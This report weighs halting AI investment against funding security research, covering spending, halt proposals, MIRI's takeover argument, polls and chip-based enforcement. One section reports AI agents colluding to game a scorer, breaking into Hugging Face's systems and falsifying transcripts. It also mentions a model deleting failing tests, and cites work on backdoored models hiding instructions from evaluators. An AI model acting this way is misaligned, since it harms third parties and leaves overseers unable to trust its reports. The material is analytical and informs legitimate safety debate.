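# Should AI investment be halted, or should security research be funded alongside it?

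## What it means to halt AI investment and to fund security research

Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. Many people, including some who run those companies, fear that the systems will become powerful before anyone knows how to control them. One proposed remedy is a halt, in which the world stops developing more capable AI for some years or with no end date. Another is a security budget, a sum or share of AI spending that companies or governments reserve for security research. Security researchers work on keeping AI systems under human control, preventing their theft and misuse, and defending against attacks that use AI.

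In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that, according to the magazine Nautilus, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No pause followed. Stronger calls for a halt came in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and outside evaluators found signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

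### How money becomes capability

A company that wants a better model pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers. The chips do the arithmetic, and the electricity runs and cools them. The data, such as text, computer code and records of solved problems, are the examples the model learns from. Researchers devise the algorithms, which are the procedures by which it learns. A company can therefore raise capability by buying more computing capacity ("compute") or by using better algorithms to get more out of the capacity it has.

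Training is the stage that builds a model. Chips process data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output is close to what the developers want. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is a very large industrial operation. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas.

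Inference is the use of a finished model. When someone types a question, the chips compute an answer without changing the numbers inside the model. A single answer costs little, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs a great many chips. The chips in today's largest data centres can both train and run models, so it is hard to tell from a construction budget how much of the money will go into new models.

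Developers now also use inference to build AI systems. *Research acceleration* lists coding agents (AI systems that carry out long programming jobs on their own) among the inputs to OpenAI's research, alongside data, human labour and compute. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI's staff say humans remain central to their work, but investment that used to buy only human labour now buys some machine labour too.

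Sales then pay for the next round of investment. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. More revenue buys more compute, which yields models that bring in more revenue. Halting AI investment therefore means breaking that loop as well as persuading outside investors to stop.

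### What the largest companies spend

The best public measure of AI investment is capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what four American companies told investors in October 2026 to expect for the full year: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from roughly $640 billion in the January forecasts. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

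These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. They include spending on warehouses and ordinary servers, although most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. They leave out Chinese companies, most researchers' pay and smaller American builders. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year.

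PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, a review of company filings, put the latest quarterly capital spending of the four companies and Oracle at $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Investors might therefore slow the build-out for financial reasons, but this would not be a halt, since any company with cash could carry on.

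### Capability research and security research

Capability research tries to make AI systems able to do more. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the behavior that led to correct ones. A team that works out how to apply this method to a new kind of problem, such as planning a chemistry experiment, is doing capability research.

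Security research, which most writers call safety research, studies how to keep AI systems within bounds. One example is a monitor that reads every command an agent issues and stops the agent when it strays from its assigned job. The monitor gives the agent's owner some control over it without adding to the agent's skills. Security research also includes alignment, the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. The border with commercial development is blurred, because customers will pay for an agent that reliably does as they ask. A company required to spend a fixed share of its budget on security would have a reason to classify borderline projects as security, so any such rule needs a definition that an auditor can apply.

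### The range of options

Proposals run from stopping everything to stopping nothing. Superintelligence, in the third row, means AI that outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks.

| Option | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero investment | All public and private money for building AI | Use of existing models |
| Worldwide halt on frontier training | Training of models more capable than today's best | Inference, smaller models, and spending on both |
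| Ban on superintelligence only | Development of AI beyond that line | All training below the line |
| Pacing | Capability gains that outrun security work | Training, at a slower rate |
| Security budget beside full-speed investment | Nothing | All development, with money reserved for security research |

A literal halt to AI investment would stop funding for software that reads hospital scans as well as for new chatbots. It would also reduce security research, because studying how models go wrong often requires training them.

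Someone can support a halt to frontier AI training without supporting a halt to AI investment. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed that factories stop making chips capable of training new frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Under that plan, companies could keep investing heavily in data centres and selling the use of finished models.

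A ban on superintelligence alone would require lawmakers to define something nobody has built. They would have to rely on stand-ins such as the compute a company uses or a model's test scores. Test scores are already becoming less reliable. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

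The best-known advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

A security budget does not change the speed of AI development. Its effect depends partly on whether the law sets it as a fixed sum or as a share of capability spending. A fixed sum becomes relatively smaller as capability spending grows.

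People support a budget for security research for different reasons. Some expect superintelligence to escape human control and would prefer a halt. They accept the budget as a fallback because the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, which makes a halt look out of reach. Others expect great benefits from AI and think research can control the risks. They would choose the budget even if a halt were possible, because a halt would delay those benefits. Amodei, who unlike them also wants pacing, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Both groups could vote for the same law, but they would disagree if the research went badly. Supporters of a halt would take the failure as a reason to stop, while the others might ask for a larger budget.

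### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all, with access to more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events.

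On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to isolate each agent from the others. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found traces of one another in a shared system, and one of them set up a message board there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

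Most of that traffic concerned a shared effort to fool the program that scored the test. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but gave the rest useful information. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as a search for clues about how the scoring worked. Around 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning included acknowledgments that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, as well as arguments that it would help the group.

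The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications were small, and when agents wrote out a motive, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention human readers. But supervisors rely on the same transcripts to learn what an agent has done.

Early accounts had made the incident look smaller. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's July disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment to steal the answers. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying more to understand the scorer than to get the answers. Nolan also reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in without help, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

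It is debatable how much the incident shows about AI in ordinary use. The test called for hacking, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Few customers' agents face impossible tasks under those conditions. The investigators looked mainly at one week and excluded earlier incidents from training and a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. But OpenAI had kept isolation in place as the safeguard, and it failed against models that no one had told to cooperate.

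Amodei granted that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that an equally misaligned swarm, with the greater skill he expects within six to twelve months, could take over much of the internet. By then, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a statement, published on 28 July, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Inside OpenAI, documented safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident.

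### METR's measurements of November 2026

As a second reason for pacing, Amodei said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR spent 11 weeks testing that claim at his company, where it studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed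 most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further gains within a year, but had little confidence in that judgement.

If the estimate is right, security researchers at Anthropic have about half as long as before between one level of capability and the next, whatever their budget. But the estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI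 Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

METR's second set of results, on 20 November, covered models that anyone can use. The results measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, that length had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models' judgement lagged behind, as METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

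An outside re-analysis supports METR's time horizon trend more than its exact hour estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the same tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic marking favour tidy problems and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. In October its agents succeeded without help on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. But these shares were up from 23% and 13% in March, so the success rate at least doubled in seven months on OpenAI's messier work too.

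In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

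## The case for stopping altogether

People who want a halt think that no amount of security funding would make it safe to keep building more capable AI with today's methods. They argue that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, that the first failure to control one may be irreversible, and that capability is growing faster than the means of control. They also argue that investment creates groups with a stake in continuing, and that these groups weaken any limit short of a full stop.

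*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the fullest version of the argument. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that studied alignment for two decades and turned mainly to policy in 2023. Its researchers believe that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques would probably lead to human extinction.

### Why MIRI thinks nobody could control it

Nobody can yet read the numbers inside a trained model as goals or reasons, so MIRI's researchers describe AI systems as "grown". Developers can reward good behaviour, but they cannot check what produced it. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected only for passing on genes yet produced people who crave sugar and fat. Those cravings once led people to nourishing food but now lead them to junk food. A model could likewise learn a goal that matches its trainers' wishes during training but not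 afterwards.

MIRI thinks a wrong goal becomes dangerous once a system can carry out long projects, because finishing them requires getting around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes, but it always plays to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to work around its operators in the same way, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it could not reach its goal if they corrected it or switched it off.

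Developers steer today's AI models largely by having people rate their answers, then training the models to give the kind of answer people prefer. This method fails when the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on the problem and wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". It disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had given it far too few resources.

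MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, so guaranteeing a budget, as Leike's complaint seems to suggest, may not be enough. It sees too few experts who can tell a sound solution from a lethal one, and it thinks everyone with a favourite proposal has a motive to oversell it. On this view, funding research before the field can judge its own results may create false confidence. MIRI could easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers.

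The July break-in at Hugging Face gives the first premise some support. OpenAI's agents went ahead with an attack they had acknowledged was out of bounds, which is the kind of gap between intended and learned behaviour that MIRI describes. But the agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and the episode does not rule out closing the gap with better methods.

### The first critical try

Engineers normally learn from failures, and AI developers rely on this more than most. MIRI argues that developers will no longer be able to do this once a system is powerful enough to overpower people, so they would have to get the first such system right. Good behaviour from a weaker system proves little, because that system never had a real opportunity to take over.

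Critics and defenders argued about this premise at length in the comments on *The Problem* at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One defender gave the analogy of raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, what its owner learns from the harmless hatchling must carry over correctly, the first time, to an adult that can burn the city down.

A critic accepted that the step exists but argued that it need not be hard. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. The difficulty depends on which conditions change and whether they affect the machine. The critic cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try but thinks they can learn a lot from earlier failures.

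The defender replied with a thought experiment in which two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. In this scenario, developers have already seen early signs of twelve and have foreseen another six. The other six would surprise them, and any one of those could be enough to let the AI take over.

Both sides agreed on the worst case, in which a system deceives its testers. Such a system would behave well only until it could win, so the tests would be worthless. There is some evidence that models can deceive. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it hid them during evaluations, but the researchers had planted them. In July OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts without being told to, but fooling an automated scorer is very different from secretly planning to seize power.

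The defender also conceded that if a couple of extra years of testing would solve the problem, the world might be able to get them by less drastic means than a worldwide shutdown. But the defender did not believe that companies would use the time well. Anthropic's Sonnet model was already deleting software tests that its code failed, and nobody had stopped development to fix that.

### Whether control can catch up

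MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from matching people to far surpassing them, because computers are faster, developers can add chips, and AI systems will increasingly do AI research. Its favourite example is the board game Go, in which programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year.

The LessWrong critics called Go a cherry-picked case. In chess, mathematics and programming, years passed between the first competent programs and any that beat the best people. A commenter sympathetic to MIRI conceded that its wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". The length of such a gap affects the danger, because people could use AI systems that were roughly level with human experts for security research. One critic guessed that three years of this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

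In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes a long plateau harder to count on. AI labour could also speed up security research if companies assigned it there. MIRI considers that plan unsound because people would be trusting unaligned systems to do the alignment work. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, said at a September conference that El Cronista's *UN* covered that it becomes extremely difficult to ensure the next model has the intended objective as AI systems take over more steps of AI development.

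### Interests that grow with the investment

The fourth premise is political: MIRI's researchers expect the economy to become so dependent on AI that shutting down the best systems gets harder each year. They think governments could still keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, but may not be able to for much longer.

Campaigners point to the record so far. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and then founded his own AI company. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former British minister, recalled that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Hunt saw no sign that they would, because each company feels compelled to keep up with the rest.

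This premise also counts against a halt. Companies that can wear down a partial limit can also block a complete one, which threatens them far more. MIRI's Technical Governance Team admits in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the political will for a halt does not exist. It therefore mainly asks for an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and institutions that governments would need to stop AI development if they decided to. People who disagree about superintelligence could support building one. MIRI has since drafted a treaty.

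### What each group would stop

The groups that campaign under the banner of a halt want quite different things.

| Who | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
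| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | The foreseeable future |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers can build them safely |
| MIRI | Frontier AI development and deployment, worldwide | Justified confidence that progress is safe, possibly after decades |
| More than 60 civil society groups and experts, September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Governments and companies meet five conditions |

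The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, collected more than 30,000 signatures for its 2023 letter. Its next appeal, which Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025, was narrower and had no end date. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

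Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the appeal and gave it a milder reading. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as saying: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. Medicines work this way, since a company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe. How much such a requirement differs from a ban depends on how soon anyone could meet it, and people who expect the science to take five years or fifty could both endorse the appeal. The second condition goes beyond safety, because the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist trusted.

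ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, also concentrates on superintelligence. Its head, Andrea Miotti, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot. Hunt, who supports the same prohibition, would let beneficial uses of AI flourish. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, would stop the training of frontier models well before superintelligence. The two groups still work together, and both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles whose other backers include trade unions and religious organisations.

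MIRI proposes the broadest and longest halt. Its governance team compared a halt with a US government race to superintelligence, with today's light regulation, and with a stand-off in which rival countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It rated the danger of losing control as low under a halt, medium in the stand-off and high in the other two. Under a halt, it also rated the risks of misuse and war as low, and the risk of the world getting stuck with a bad regime as medium. The ratings are the team's own judgement, and it lists slower benefits and difficulty of implementation among the drawbacks of a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in April, repeats the conclusion that every other course carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

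The newest call for a halt came on 29 September 2026, when more than 60 organisations and experts demanded an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In their text, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they mention the threat to human existence, but they also object to harms that AI is already causing, including mass fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. They also raise the issue of consent, saying a handful of companies should not decide "what level of danger the public should accept".

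They are also the only group in the table to make a direct demand of investors, asking them to pause financing for frontier AI and press the companies they own to stop. This would not end all AI investment, since money could still go to other kinds of AI. The five conditions for lifting the moratorium are independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and serious incidents, legal liability for companies and executives, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance. Most of these are ordinary regulation. Governments could meet them without solving the alignment of superintelligence, so this moratorium might end decades before MIRI's.

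Many people who share the alarm have not asked for a halt. Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory testing and common standards on 21 September, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

### AI as a normal technology

The most thorough objection to the superintelligence argument comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, and they object to treating it as "a separate species". They argue that a new method must become a usable product and then spread through workplaces, and that each step takes time. In a slide presentation of the same title, based on the paper, Narayanan stresses how far good models can be from useful products.

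*AI as Normal Technology* also disputes the claim that control depends on giving a machine the right goals. A summary of the paper lists other means of control, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Factories and computer networks already use such measures against faults and intruders. MIRI replies that people will keep giving AI more access because they build it to have large effects on the world.

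The Hugging Face incident contains evidence for each side. OpenAI's isolation failed, but Hugging Face contained the break-in on its own, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. The incident also shows a limit to their argument about slow adoption, because the agents did the damage during a developer's internal test, before anyone could adopt them as a product.

Other critics doubt that adoption will stay slow. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China create special economic zones to remove obstacles to adoption. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the label because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. *AI is not normal technology* includes the suggestion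 that people like the essay because they want it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence against the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restricting a technology to a few approved groups creates single points of failure and concentrates power. This objection would hold even if AI were more dangerous than they think. MIRI's answer is a treaty that binds every country equally, which it thinks carries less risk of tyranny than letting one government win the AI race.

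Their doubts weaken the civil society groups' case much less. A review in the law journal Jotwell explains that the two authors oppose aggressive laws aimed at superintelligence because they think measures designed now would miss their target, but that this argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Someone could accept their whole view and still want strict regulation, though hardly a moratorium lasting decades.

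### How likely experts think disaster is

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Few other experts go that high. Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he said his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%. Leike's estimate in 2023 was between 10% and 90%. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% in September 2026, although he called the risk from present models low.

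These figures cannot simply be averaged, because Hubinger's covers ten years, Hinton's lower one covers twenty, and MIRI's depends on what governments do. All are personal judgements, with no record of similar events to test them against. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the premise behind them. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he considered today's language models overrated and headed for a dead end, and called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn of the danger while building such systems.

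The spread weakens MIRI's claim to near-certainty more than it weakens the case for worrying. One of MIRI's sharpest critics on LessWrong would have objected less if it had written only that AI seems extremely dangerous and human survival seems uncertain.

### What the public wants

American pollsters have found broad unease about AI, but the share of people who want it stopped depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, Data for Progress described to more than 1,300 likely voters a bill that would pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The same month, Politico asked 2,064 adults a simpler question, and 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know, as The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026). A few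 days later, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

The most popular position is thus a conditional pause or a slowdown, which is closer to Russell's reading of the 2025 statement than to MIRI's programme. Public support for preventing superintelligence dates back to at least 2023, when a poll reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* found that 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent it. A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll found 64% opposed to building it before scientists agreed it was safe. Organisations that favour restrictions paid for both polls, so the wording of the questions deserves some caution.

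Fear of extinction from AI is common, but less so than fear of job losses and hacking. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 86% support for independent safety standards. In an Associated Press-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

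All of these polls were American, and a worldwide halt would need support in other countries too. Local restrictions on new data centres may be the measure that comes closest to slowing investment. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an earlier Associated Press poll in which about 60% favoured limits on them, with water supplies and electricity prices among the shared concerns.

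## How a halt would be carried out and checked

A government that wanted to halt AI development could restrict its funding, the chips it uses, the training runs that build models, or the research that makes those runs more productive. Different groups control each of these, and people can evade restrictions on any of them. MIRI's draft treaty, the most detailed plan so far, would restrict chips, training and research together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a limit on compute would fail without a limit on research.

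### Money

Public money is the simplest to stop, since a legislature can leave research grants and tax breaks out of its next budget. But it pays for little frontier AI development. The boards of a few companies control most of the spending, and much of the money comes from the companies' own sales, so a government would have to forbid private investment outright. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do this for the systems it classes as most dangerous. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that draws on the bill's text, nobody could fund, develop, possess or deploy such a system.

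A funding ban would be hard to enforce. The same chips can train and run models, so lenders would have to trust borrowers to say how they used a loan. Investors could also move their money to a country without a ban.

Construction is easier to stop than payments because a data centre needs land, a grid connection and local permits. More than 3,000 data centres are planned or under construction in the United States, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on the financial risks of the AI boom. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to stop new construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would also cover upgrades to existing centres and restrict chip exports to countries without comparable laws.

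Local voters have moved faster than Congress. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, with about 33 restrictive ones passing, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Most of the concern was about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of support for a halt. The restrictions are also easy to get around, since a developer turned away by one county can build in the next one, or abroad. A national moratorium would be harder to escape and would cap the growth of American compute within a few years, but it would not stop OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-6 Astra at the Texas site it already uses.

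### Chips

Every advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists the main ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Fithian told Nautilus that a single German company supplies the mirrors for those machines, and that China, which has come closest to doing without foreign suppliers, can build only the second-best type of machine.

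Because there are so few plants, inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, and governments could stop production altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that frontier chip factories are too big and complex to hide, at least today. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting the tightest controls on lithography machines, because investigators can trace a $400 million purchase more easily than a $40,000 one.

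Chips already sold would be the main gap in enforcing a halt. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding what buyers already hold. Scher and colleagues argue that the older chips would remain a danger even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

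Their draft therefore has intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspected site. Anyone holding chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Fithian is fairly optimistic about the search because businesses declare expensive equipment to deduct its cost from their taxes. But a defence ministry files no tax return, so searchers looking for its secret data centre would have only the seller's records and electricity data.

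### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and their co-authors proposed that factories make "inference-only" chips, which would restrict users' ability to perform operations that training requires but running a finished model does not. Holliday said that such chips could run existing models very efficiently, but that even a large number of them would be of no practical use for training the next one. Manufacturers could go further and build chips that run only models that have passed safety standards. The limits on training would apply equally to human engineers and to an AI system trying to train its successor.

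The plan's main advantage is that part of the enforcement is built into the chip and lasts as long as the chip does. Its weakness is the changeover, because the old chips can still be used to train models while the new ones are being designed and produced. Governments would have to register the vast majority of the old chips and check what they were being used for, so the proposal has the same search problem as MIRI's draft.

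Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes that problem manageable. Anyone cheating would have to hide a training run like the one behind GPT-6 Astra, and he said all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The authors assume the United States and China each want to pause if they can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday added that the United States could stop alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but both countries would have to take part for the halt to last the full ten years.

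Inference-only chips would also let people keep improving algorithms with help from AI agents, because an agent that writes and criticises training code is only running inference. OpenAI's researchers already use such agents heavily, so training methods could be much better after ten years of inference-only production, ready for use on the first chips that can run them.

### Training runs

The developer decides when to start a training run, and the owner of the data centre, often another company, supplies the chips. A government could forbid both from exceeding a set number of operations, the total additions and multiplications in a run. Regulators like this measure because it is known before the model exists, while dangerous abilities may be discovered only afterwards.

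MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which was the best model of its day. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models of any size.

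The US bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A chip of about the H100's class can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends more than half of its time waiting for data, so it delivers perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 289,000 days, to train a model at the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to MIRI's thresholds.

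| Size of run | Work for one chip | On 16 chips | On 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (MIRI: approval needed above this) | 289 days | 18 days | 42 minutes |
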